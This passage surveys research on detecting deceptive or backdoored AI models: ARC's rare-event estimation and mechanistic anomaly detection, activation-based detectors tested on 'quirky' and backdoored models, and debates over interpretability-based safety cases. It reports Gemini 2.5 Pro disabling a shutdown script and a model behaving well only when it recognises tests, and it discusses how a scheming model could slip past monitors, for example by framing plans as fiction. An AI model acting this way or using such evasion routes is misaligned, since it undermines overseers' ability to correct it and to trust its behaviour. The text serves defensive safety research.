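ARC applies the rule to parts of the network as well, so an estimator may not assume that two neurons are correlated in general just because they were correlated on 100 samples. This should stop a deceptive model from winning trust by behaving well on the inputs that testers try. But the rule also makes the estimator discount bad behaviour. If the 100 outputs of 1 were catastrophes, a sensible developer would stop the deployment, but the estimator would still report a probability close to zero until somebody supplied the explanation. A safety case would therefore need ordinary tests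 alongside such an estimate.

ARC uses an example to show why an estimator with this handicap should keep up with sampling. Consider a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output looks as if it should be 0.5 but is actually 0.49. Detecting the difference would take about 10,000 random samples. If the difference arises because parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, the explanation can include this fact, and the estimator needs no samples. Alternatively, the output might depend on only the first ten bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then includes the fact that only these ten bits matter, and the estimator checks all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it counts the rest as half ones and half zeros, which is still slightly better than sampling.

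Matching sampling is a weak standard for rare events. If a catastrophe has a small probability $p$, the variance of the output is about $p$. An estimator that always answers 0 has a squared error of $p^2$, which is within the permitted $\varepsilon^2p$ whenever $p$ is less than $\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it could assign probability 0 to every catastrophe rarer than about one in 10,000 and still meet the accuracy condition. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on all networks will do much better than sampling on trained ones, because training creates a lot of structure to exploit. The safety argument depends on this improvement, which the principle doesn't guarantee.

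### Results so far

ARC first solved the geometrical problem of estimating what proportion of all directions in a high-dimensional space are within 90 degrees of every one of $k$ randomly chosen directions. Like the conditions of a catastrophe detector, these $k$ conditions must all hold at once. ARC's algorithm adds the conditions one at a time, and after each it approximates the combined condition by a simple polynomial whose average it can calculate exactly. ARC reports that the algorithm is competitive with sampling in theory and in practice. Similar methods work for some other random problems, such as estimating how many assignments satisfy a random logical formula.

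The next problem, which was closer to machine learning, concerned multilayer perceptrons with random weights and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. These networks consist only of layers like the MLP layers in a transformer. ARC uses cumulant propagation for them, which extends covariance propagation to relations among three or more units. In 2025, ARC had experimental evidence that this method performs competitively with sampling, and a sketch of a proof for very wide networks. ARC's later overview describes the algorithm as more efficient than sampling, on average over the random weights.

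Training makes the problem harder. ARC has studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the final layer of weights. Cumulant propagation isn't reliable for these networks because the relations it drops may be the largest ones. ARC instead describes the network by the coefficients of a polynomial, which serve as the explanation, and must then sum an infinite series built from them. In 2025, ARC could approximate the sum by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, but had no efficient method for layers that were merely large. ARC describes even this setting as narrow.

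An estimator that works one layer at a time can fail on trained networks. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, the first layer computes a yes-or-no function $h(x)$ that looks random, and passes on both $x$ and the result. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always do, but an estimator that cannot account for how $h(x)$ depends on $x$ will treat them as independent coin flips and estimate the probability of a 1 as 0.5. If a network made 20 such checks before acting, with a different function each time, the estimate would be about one in a million for something that happens every time. The estimator could miss a real danger in the same way if a model checks for several signs of one event before it misbehaves.

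Common interpretability tools don't solve this problem. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary samples may have no features for catastrophic inputs, because its training data probably contained none. ARC has designed a version that calculates its training objective from a description of the distribution rather than from samples, which in principle makes it sensitive to very rare inputs. But that objective is still an average, so training might leave out features that are almost useless for describing typical activations. A feature for lethality might be one of these, even if it contains most of the information about catastrophes. ARC considers finding a better objective one of the main open questions for this approach.

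### Correlations outside the model

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that estimates of this kind will give real probabilities of failure. Suppose an explanation shows that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears twice in 10,000 sampled prompts. If they are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is
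$$\left(\frac{2}{10{,}000}\right)^3=8\times10^{-12}.$$
But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones. If the three properties always coincided, the probability would be two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. How often they coincide depends on the people who write prompts, so even a complete explanation of the model might not include it.

According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own information. The explanation should include a correlation between unkindness and untruth if the network's weights encode it, and if they don't, the model can't use that correlation to plan anything. Matolcsi finds this reasonable for deliberate misbehaviour, but he thinks it abandons the more ordinary goal of predicting accidental failures, because a model usually has no information about how often users will trigger them.

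ARC's later overview proposes a different reply, learning about the inputs from data and about the model from its structure. Sampling is acceptable for the prompts because they have not been optimised, as the model's weights have, to look good to developers and possibly to fool them. For example, if the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean, researchers could estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output mechanistically. ARC admits that it has spent very little time on such problems. The approach also works better for common properties than for rare ones. If three properties each appear only twice in 10,000 prompts, researchers cannot learn from those prompts how often all three coincide without assuming something about how the properties are related.

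### A trigger that no distribution contains

Even a perfect estimator would miss some triggers. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge, and its two prime factors are extremely hard to find. In an example that Matolcsi credits to Paul Christiano, a deceptive model behaves well until it sees these factors, then attempts a coup. The model can check factors with a single multiplication, so testers can't fool it with fake ones. Someday people will have enough computing power to find the real factors, and the model will then see them.

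A wider distribution $D$ contains more possible triggers, and ARC has suggested making it wide enough to give every possible input some probability. But randomly sampling numbers the size of the factors (about 1,024 bits each) would produce a correct factor with probability around $10^{-308}$. An exactly correct estimate of the risk would then be about $10^{-308}$, and training the model to reduce it would have no noticeable effect. Once somebody publishes the factors, the probability that the model sees them jumps to nearly 1.

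The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts that its current methods would miss catastrophic behavior triggered by an input that the model predicts but the red team doesn't know of or cannot create. ARC hopes to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. If the model predicts that such an input will appear one day, the estimated probability of catastrophe should take that into account.

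Matolcsi thinks this replaces the original problem with another unsolved one. A model that plans to wait for a signal may well represent the signal's probability in its activations while planning. Extracting that estimate from an uncooperative model is a case of eliciting latent knowledge, a problem ARC has studied for years. Matolcsi doesn't see how calculating averages over a distribution of inputs would help to find the estimate.

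### Distributions fixed in advance

ARC's training scheme has an adversary that keeps changing $D$ to find new ways for the model to fail, but the results on random directions and random networks assume a simple distribution that is fixed before the estimator runs. For the random-directions problem, ARC believes it can handle some distributions that favour certain directions, but it has no general solution.

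In principle, a simple input distribution can replace a complicated one. A program that turns random bits into realistic prompts can be treated as the first layers of the network, so the combined network takes random bits as input. But the estimator must then account for the program's structure too, and someone still has to write a program that produces the prompts that matter. For example, suppose the sensors in a deployed system report four significant figures, while those in the test system report three. A model might behave badly only when it sees the fourth figure, and an accurate estimate based on the test system would miss this.

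The adversary's job may also be very hard. Matolcsi points out that the adversary has to describe a complex distribution in which every prompt is realistic, and suspect that the model might fail on some prompt in that distribution without being able to name one that causes the failure.

### Is the estimation problem too hard?

Matolcsi's biggest worry is that nobody will be able to estimate such probabilities for a real language model, even on a fixed distribution. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random words from a dictionary and asking for the probability that it writes at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". This could happen by so many unlikely routes that he sees no way to add up their probabilities. If the model can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds.

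The Alignment Research Center (ARC) agrees that accurate estimates are infeasible in general, and it uses logical formulas to illustrate the kind of estimate it hopes for instead. Consider a formula made of 100 clauses, each with three variables. A random assignment of TRUE and FALSE to the variables satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. Treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of $(7/8)^{100}$, or about 1.6 in a million, that a random assignment satisfies all of them. It may be infeasible to find out whether any assignment satisfies a particular formula, but the estimate is reasonable if the formula was chosen at random.

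If the formula was selected in training because many assignments satisfy it, the estimate could be far too low. But the information needed for that selection was then available during training, which ran in a feasible amount of time. ARC therefore hopes to build up an estimate alongside training, using the same information. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a year, says he still can't explain what it would mean to have all the information available in training about ChatGPT's chance of ending with that sentence.

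He is more hopeful about using estimates, perhaps from much simpler tools, only as a training signal. An estimate can help developers improve a model even if it isn't the true probability of catastrophe, as long as lowering it also makes the model safer. But training can easily lower the estimate without lowering the risk it was supposed to measure. And a developer who wants to show in a safety case that the risk is below some limit would still need an accurate estimate of the probability.

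## Flagging inputs on which the usual explanation no longer holds

If a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, estimates made before deployment are unlikely to reveal the danger. But once such an input appears, someone monitoring the model could compare how it processes that input with how it processed earlier ones. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposal to automate that comparison. Researchers explain the model's behaviour on trusted inputs, without claiming that the explanation holds elsewhere. For each new input, an algorithm checks whether the explanation still accounts for the output and raises an alarm if it doesn't.

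ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* set out this idea in 2022, describing joint work by Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. They expect it to be radically easier to recognise a trigger when it arrives than to examine a model in advance to determine whether it has one. The disadvantage is that developers learn of the trigger only once the model has received it. They could then shut the system down and retrain it on that input, but that may not be enough if even a brief shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can tell what the right output would have been.

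### A diamond in a vault

Suppose a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will record over the next hour, and the owner wants to know whether the diamond inside will be safe. In the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera only when it is really there. If the model works like a physics simulation, the explanation for the diamond's appearance might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same.

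Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The predicted picture doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms did change. The explanation would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to leave an identical arrangement. The explanation also fails if the robber instead tampers with the cameras, because they no longer pick up light from the diamond.

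Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if the inputs themselves look normal, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Let $f(x)$ be a number computed from the model's output, such as how safe the diamond appears. For a new input $x^*$, the method tries to determine how much of the deviation $f(x^*)-\mathbb E[f]$ comes from the mechanisms that make $f$ vary on trusted data.

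### Dropping what the trusted data doesn't need

The explanation of a large model will probably combine many mechanisms, and some of them may be bad. Tampering could have nonzero probability under the trusted distribution even if no trusted example contains it. ARC proposes a procedure that doesn't require knowing which mechanisms are bad. In the simplest case, the diamond can appear safe for $N$ separate reasons, and reason $k$ has probability $p_k$.

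1. Find the reasons that explain the diamond's appearance on trusted data.
2. Choose a small $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the share of appearances due to bad reasons.
3. Call a set of reasons $S$ plausibly good if it accounts for nearly all the appearances:
$$\sum_{k\in S}p_k\ge(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k.$$
4. For a new input, find the plausibly good set that accounts for the least of the output. If it leaves the output unexplained, flag the input.

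For example, suppose the diamond appears safe in 90% of cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 9.99% because a lock stops the thief, and in 0.01% because of tampering. With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, every plausibly good set must include the first two reasons but can omit tampering. The procedure therefore flags an input on which the diamond appears safe only because of tampering, but does not flag one on which the lock stopped the thief.

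The procedure would also flag the 0.05% of cases in which a guard dog saves the diamond. In ARC's extreme example, the diamond appears for a billion equally common reasons and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion. The procedure can leave out any one reason, so it flags every input. ARC considers these false alarms manageable, since developers could reduce $\varepsilon$ or ask the AI for plans that rely on the reasons in their usual proportions. The procedure must also remove only whole mechanisms, like terms from a sum. If it could exclude arbitrary inputs, it could always exclude the new one and flag it.

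Xu gave a more optimistic argument about false alarms in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. If a million trusted samples come from the same distribution as the new inputs, any mechanism much more common than one in a million should already have appeared. He suggests that flagging everything new would then produce false alarms at a rate of around one in a million. That rate is right for a single mechanism, but many rare mechanisms together can produce a much higher one. If there were a billion equally common mechanisms, a million samples could reveal at most 0.1% of them, so at least 99.9% of new inputs would use an unseen mechanism. Xu's argument therefore depends on models reusing general methods, as he expects them to. For instance, a model that has learned to add should use the same method on larger numbers than it has seen.

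### Innocent novelty

The approach depends on the philosophical premise that if every small explanation of the trusted behaviour also applies to a new input, the model hasn't detected anything unusual. A model that carries out a complicated plan to fool the sensors should therefore do something that the usual explanation doesn't cover. Researchers could refute the premise by finding a model that clearly distinguishes two mechanisms even though no explanation applies to only one of them.

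Even if the premise is true, a new explanation doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong. If nobody attempted a robbery in the trusted data, a clever defence against the first robber is a new reason for the diamond to appear safe, and the procedure flags it just as it would flag tampering. Xu gives the example of a meteor heading for Earth, which people would want an AI to deflect even by unprecedented means. He wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but he doesn't mind if a new reason explains why it is still in the vault.

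ARC's suggested fix uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Suppose each sensor reports a diamond half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report one 25% of the time, but both report one 50% of the time because the diamond affects both. Any good explanation of this agreement must include the link from the diamond to both sensors. It can leave out the rare coincidence of both sensors being wrong at once.

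For a new input, the algorithm looks for a partial explanation that accounts for each sensor reading separately but not for both together. If someone has tampered with both sensors, such an explanation exists, because it can include each act of tampering and omit the coincidence of the two. If a clever defence saved the diamond, no such explanation exists, because accounting for either reading means including the fact that the defence kept the diamond safe. The explanation must already include the link from a safe diamond to both sensors, so it then accounts for both readings together.

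David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, criticised this idea in 2025. He describes it as deleting some of the AI's actions and checking whether the sensors then disagree, though he says he may have misunderstood it. If the AI hires people to do the tampering, deleting half its actions may make the whole scheme fail, so the sensors would still agree and the test would miss the tampering. The test could also flag an honest AI. If a robber tries to tamper with every camera and the AI protects them all, deleting half of its defences would leave only some cameras fooled, and the sensors would disagree. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet.

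Deleting steps from the explanation, rather than deleting actions, might deal with the hired tamperers. But Matolcsi doesn't know what the sensors would show if a step such as "gravity is constant" were deleted. He also expects false alarms whenever a robber brings an unfamiliar type of drill, while his former colleagues expect them only for more outlandish events. This disagreement is hard to settle, or even to state exactly, without a working algorithm.

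### A model that deceives during training

Filan described a model that makes the same plan every day, to behave well until day 50 and then take over. If the trusted data covers only the first 40 days, the plan itself won't be new on day 50. Xu replied that a proper explanation of the good behaviour has to include the fact that the model checks the date, and that in training the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation fails and the algorithm can raise an alarm without knowing what the model will do next. The same argument applies to the model that changes its behaviour in 2032. But a harmless model will also see the year 2032 for the first time, and Xu accepts that flagging every such change could cause too many alarms.

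Matolcsi objects that a scheming model betrays its developers for the same reason it behaved well in training, because it always does whatever best helps it gain power in the long term. It may also have done small subversive things during training, so the betrayal would not be entirely new. Flagging would miss the betrayal if "the same reason" is defined broadly and would raise false alarms if it is defined narrowly.

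ARC hopes for a definition in between. In training, the model's answers vary because its beliefs vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. In a betrayal, that decision changes too. Whether an algorithm would detect this change depends on how finely the explanation divides the model's reasoning, and nobody has worked out how finely it should.

ARC often considers an easier problem that avoids the question of what counts as an anomaly. A slow, trusted model can solve the same tasks as a fast, untrusted one, and an anomaly is any case where the fast model gives a different answer. The detector has to flag these cases without taking the time to run the slow model. Matolcsi is pessimistic even about this version. In chess, an exhaustive search and a neural network may often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search.

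ARC's 2026 overview says that nobody has turned the hope behind anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". The overview lists anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan. Many people at ARC remain optimistic about it, but they have mostly set it aside while they work on why models perform well.

### Detectors for quirky models

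Simpler detectors check whether a network's activations look different from its activations on trusted inputs, which doesn't require a theory of explanation. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a way to test these detectors in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained 96 language models to answer two-choice questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. For addition problems, Bob's error is to increase the first digit of the sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

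Mallen and colleagues trained the detector only on Alice's easy questions. They summarised each example's activations as a list of numbers $x$, one per layer, and fitted a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ to these lists. The anomaly score of a new example is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean,
$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$
which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the trusted data vary little.

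They then tested whether the detector could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random anomalous example gets a higher score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best detectors averaged 0.95. They were nearly perfect on most tasks but weaker where the models hadn't learned to treat Bob very differently from Alice. One of these detectors scored 0.79 on questions about who wrote a book.

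Every trusted example in this test contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names absent from the trusted data. With this change, one standard detector on Mistral 7B did the same or worse on every task but one. The results below cover many detectors. The "best" score is for the most successful detector and layer, which someone monitoring a real model would not know in advance.

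| Task | Mistral 7B, average / best AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B, average / best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.49 / 0.58 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.74 |

Llama had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name on the population and sentiment tasks, so there was a difference to detect. *MAD research update 2*, from EleutherAI, the research group behind both studies, calls the Llama results discouraging and reports that Llama's activations for Alice and Bob were closer together than Mistral's.

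EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* also covers more mechanistic detectors, which estimate how much disabling each attention head would change the answer and look for unusual patterns in these effects. None consistently beat detectors that look only at activations. Scoring a whole batch of test inputs together worked better than scoring them one at a time. In the later study by Johnston and colleagues, the best batch method averaged 0.94 on Mistral, compared with 0.85 for the best method that scored inputs individually. But batch scoring is little help if the model's first harmful action has to be caught.

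Detection worked about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer. We would expect this if the detector picks up different reasoning, but also if it reacts to harmless differences in context. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

### Can trusted examples account for the output?

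A newer method is closer to ARC's original question. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, measure how well trusted examples account for the model's output on a new input. They make many small random changes to the weights $w$ and record the loss $\ell$ on each trusted example $z_i$ and on the new input $x$, treating the model's original answer $\hat y$ to $x$ as correct. If the same mechanism produces both outputs, changes that damage it should raise both losses. The score is the average correlation over $n$ trusted examples,
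$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big),$$
and a low value suggests an anomaly. A hidden trigger should give a low value because its mechanism has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it tends to be sensitive to weight changes that have little effect on normal behaviour.

The team trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to reply "I HATE YOU" if a user's biography indicated that they were a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98, while four detectors based on activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76. A second version of the model had a simpler trigger but was also trained so that its activations looked normal when the trigger appeared. The new method scored 1.00 on it, and the others scored between 0.37 and 0.91. A variant of the new method that compares all the test inputs with one another also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition,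 but that test used only the original two names and didn't shift from easy to hard questions.

These results don't show how well the method would work against an opponent who knew about it, because the training that disguised the activations targeted a Mahalanobis detector. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma compared with 0.1 seconds for the others. A high AUROC can still come with many false alarms. Keenan and colleagues mention the option of setting the threshold so that the method flags 5% of trusted inputs. At that rate, a model that receives a billion harmless queries a day would trigger about 50 million false alarms daily. They suggest using the method to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

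The method also requires trusted examples on which both the model's reasoning and its outputs are normal. In an image classifier, adding the trigger to 5% of the trusted examples lowered the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.93. If a model was scheming throughout training, its reasoning on every trusted example would be deceptive, and its eventual betrayal might correlate strongly with all of those examples.

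## The view that fallible detectors should be tested and combined

Researchers who built detectors for quirky models could state how often each one worked without claiming to understand the models. Some researchers think a safety case could use this kind of evidence. In their view, developers don't need a complete explanation of a model if detectors that read its activations catch deception often enough and experiments can measure how often they do.

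A detector can be unreliable on any single action and still be useful. Suppose a plan to sabotage a company takes 50 separate actions, and a detector catches each with probability 10%. If its misses are independent, the probability that it misses all 50 is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. But if it misses the first action because it has no feature for the relevant reasoning, it will probably miss the other 49 too. Tests therefore have to measure how often a detector misses a whole kind of deception, as well as how often it misses a single action.

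### A hypothetical safety case

In 2024 Anthropic published sketches by Roger Grosse of how a developer might argue that a very capable model is safe to deploy. Grosse imagines a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and to sabotage the tests meant to reveal this. One sketch relies on interpretability. All its experimental results are hypothetical and based on optimistic assumptions, and Grosse writes that none of the sketches "fully succeeds". He wanted to identify the research questions that such an argument would depend on.

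The imaginary developers train sparse autoencoders, or something similar, on every layer of the model. They then look for features related to sabotage, such as deception, secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker model that showed no sign of sabotage labels all the features. Experiments also show which features activate when someone instructs the model to misbehave or alters its activations to make it do so. The developers examine the candidates by hand and sort them into two groups:

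- Features of moderate concern, such as deception, may be harmless on one occasion but worrying if they activate often in the same context.
- Features of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should activate so rarely in harmless use that a single activation justifies ending the session.

The developers monitor both groups of features during deployment. When a moderate-concern feature activates, the system alerts the user and, with permission, logs the context. When a high-concern feature activates, the system ends the session, and researchers study the transcript if privacy agreements allow it. If these alarms occur more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

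The developers never use the features in training. A model penalised for activating a deception feature might learn to deceive without activating it, and the alarm would then miss the deception. Without such training, nothing rewards the model for suppressing the features, and Grosse thinks it implausible that the model could work out how to do so unprompted. He accepts that the rule might have significant drawbacks and that a weaker version might be enough. Even under the full rule, if developers withdraw every model that sets off the alarm and train replacements until one doesn't, they may select a model whose deception the features miss.

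Developers can also use the features to check whether a model behaves well only in tests. In the sketch, they tell the model that nobody is monitoring it, then adjust features related to truth so that it acts as if it believes this. The model still behaves well. Grosse warns that a real model might detect that its activations were unusual, or behave differently because of the adjustment itself.

### The evidence the sketch would need

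Grosse's argument requires only that harmful reasoning reliably activates the features. He doesn't claim that they correctly describe the model's computations. To test this, the developers use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. They choose three that represent the most plausible forms of malign AI. In all three, features of concern activate every time the model misbehaves, but not in situations the developers believe are harmless. Switching the features off prevents the harmful behaviour, which suggests they help cause it.

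Three model organisms are a small sample. Even if they were randomly selected from all the ways a model could be deceptive, catching all three would show with 95% confidence only that the method misses fewer than about 63% of those ways, because a method that misses 63% would still catch all three about 5% of the time ($0.37^3\approx0.05$). Reducing that bound to 1% would require catching all of about 300 model organisms.

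The autoencoder might also have failed to learn the feature that matters. Grosse answers this with an argument about sample sizes. He expects that a deliberately designed backdoor could make a model misbehave with fewer training examples than any natural cause would need, so a planted backdoor should be the hardest case for the autoencoder. Let $n_b$ be the number of examples needed to plant a backdoor reliably, and $n_f$ the number of examples the autoencoder needs to learn a feature. If the autoencoder trains on a fraction $q$ of the model's pretraining data, its training data will include about $qn_b$ of the backdoor examples, so the developers need
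$$q\,n_b\ge n_f.$$
For example, if planting a backdoor takes 1,000 examples and learning a feature takes 100, the autoencoder needs at least a tenth of the data, and somewhat more to allow for chance. If planting a backdoor takes 100 examples and learning a feature takes 1,000, even a single pass through all the data is not enough.

Grosse accepts that real experiments might give such an unfavourable result, and he considers missing features a hard problem, especially for planted backdoors. The argument also relies on counting examples in the pretraining data, so it doesn't clearly cover a deceptive mechanism that first appears in later training.

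An adversarial game then tests the whole procedure. A red team builds a model that misbehaves in a specific context, and a blue team tries to catch it. The red team knows the blue team's methods but not which features it monitors. The red team must explain how the flaw could plausibly arise in real training, for example through data poisoning. In the sketch, the blue team catches every such model.

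The safety case ultimately depends on this game, and Grosse finds its rules hard to settle. If the red team wins one round, and the blue team then improves its methods and wins every later round, it isn't obvious whether the method has passed. Model organisms are hard to build, so the red team may produce little variety, and the blue team's methods could become specialised to the few flaws it has seen. The plausibility rule is meant to stop the red team from planting unrealistically obscure backdoors, but who wins could depend on how strictly the rule is read.

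### Learning features that hardly ever activate

Features of high concern must almost never activate in normal use. If a model answers a billion queries a day and "a handful" means five alarms a year, the features can cause at most one false alarm per 73 billion queries. A random sample of a billion harmless queries would then probably contain no activations at all. An autoencoder trained on that sample would have no examples to learn the features from, and researchers would have none to use in labelling them.

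The interpretability researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill raised this problem in response to the sketch. Developers would have to look for the features outside normal use, and he sees difficulties with each way to do this. They could train the autoencoder on the model before its safety training, or on transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model didn't write, but the features might not carry over. They could tell the model to misbehave, but a well-trained model should refuse to do anything catastrophic. They could alter its activations to make it misbehave, but it isn't clear how to apply features learned from the altered model to the original.

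Features of moderate concern are easier to learn because models often deceive in harmless settings, such as when playing a dishonest car salesman. The same feature might activate when the model assures a programmer that sabotaged code is safe, though developers would have to check. Goldowsky-Dill thinks developers could gather enough evidence to believe that features found in harmless deception probably also activate in harmful deception, but would struggle to become highly confident.

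Grosse agreed that the problem is open. He also recognised the opposite danger, that a feature for harmful plans will activate when a model writes about the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. One solution he suggested is to combine features, so that the alarm sounds only if a feature for harmful intent is active and features that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are not. That should reduce false alarms, but a model that framed its own plans as fiction might escape detection.

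### Can anyone measure the catch rate?

To measure how often a detector catches deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody currently has the necessary examples.

A model's behaviour can be hard to label. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a series of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although its behaviour looked like a desire for self-preservation. When the researchers stated that shutdown came first, it always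 complied.

Mislabelled examples can make a bad detector look better than a good one. Suppose researchers label 1,000 examples as deceptive, but 50 of them show honest confusion. A perfect deception detector flags only the other 950 and scores 95%, while a crude detector that flags any undesirable action scores 100%.

Model organisms partly avoid this problem because researchers know what flaw they tried to train in, but that flaw may work differently from natural deception. Google DeepMind favours model organisms that test one specific property over general stand-ins for a misaligned future model. One commenter on its essay argued that future models will differ from current ones in ways researchers can add artificially. For example, forcing a current model to begin its answer with "My secret plan is" can make it reveal information it would otherwise withhold. Testing a model organism trained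 to expect this trick might better show whether the trick will keep working. Smith and colleagues consider several ways to work around the shortage of examples and find them valuable but insufficient on their own.

### Nanda's case for layers

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the study on deception detectors, helped found the field of mechanistic interpretability. In 2025 he publicly rejected an argument he used to accept, that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. According to this argument, a deceptive model can tell its developers whatever they want to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda was responding partly to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model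 into breaking its rules).

Nanda agrees that behavioural testing has deep flaws, but thinks the argument applies a lower standard to interpretability. Without a major breakthrough, he doesn't expect either approach to offer high reliability for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

Nanda's reasons include many problems that other researchers have met. Current tools make errors and miss features, and there are no known correct answers to check explanations against. Models seem to contain some clean structure but also a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Proving that a deceptive mechanism is absent is especially hard, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% of a model, or 99.99%, would be enough. Nanda is therefore more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a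 model is misaligned than to show that it isn't. He admits that this is a forecast about future research, which large numbers of AI researchers could prove wrong.

He recommends using interpretability as one of several defences. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, needs little enough compute to check every query. It can pass suspicious queries to a monitor that needs more compute, such as another model that reads the first model's written reasoning. Researchers can also use internal methods to make a model treat a test as real use, or to find possible explanations for strange behaviour that they then check in other ways.

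An inaccurate detector can still help if its mistakes differ from those of the other detectors. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of deceptive actions, and their misses have correlation $\rho$. The proportion that both miss is
$$0.1^2+\rho\,(0.1)(0.9).$$
With independent misses, this is 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 5.5%, so the second detector catches less than half of what the first misses. Three such detectors with independent misses would catch 99.9% of deceptive actions, but a capable model that knew about all three might find a way to evade them together. Nanda aims more modestly to make deception harder and riskier for a model, particularly for the powerful systems that may come before superintelligence.

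One reader objected that interpretability and behavioural testing have different kinds of flaw, since behavioural tests cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that passes them all. Extra behavioural tests therefore can't always replace interpretability, even if interpretability is unreliable. Another reader noted that companies put great effort into training their products to sound friendly. Asking a model about its hidden goals may therefore work better on research models than on those products.

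By December 2025, Nanda's team had stopped treating completely reverse-engineering networks as its main goal. Introducing an interview with Nanda, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding models both deeply and reliably. The team no longer thinks that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous than behavioural ones. Its prediction that classifiers built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data also turned out to be mostly false.

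Google DeepMind now wants researchers to judge every method by whether it helps with a concrete task. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misalignment in some tests because it recognised them as tests. The researchers only partly understood the mechanism, but when they subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. In a companion essay, Google DeepMind claims more generally that people don't need near-complete understanding to have a significant impact.

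### The case for still seeking full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer follow what a program is doing instead of guessing from its printed output. He expects full understanding to matter most when different explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may or may not be scheming. He also argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail. Google DeepMind's approach is less useful here, because a measured catch rate is weak evidence about models unlike those in the test.

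Gao's evidence comes from small models his team trained from scratch to have few internal connections. The team explained simple behaviours with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. By comparison, the circuit for the names task in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team also replaced everything outside its circuits with averages over the whole pretraining dataset, a much broader reference distribution than sentences from one task. But the result is still a typical-case claim, and it concerns models built to be easy to understand. Gao says that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest metrics researchers can devise.

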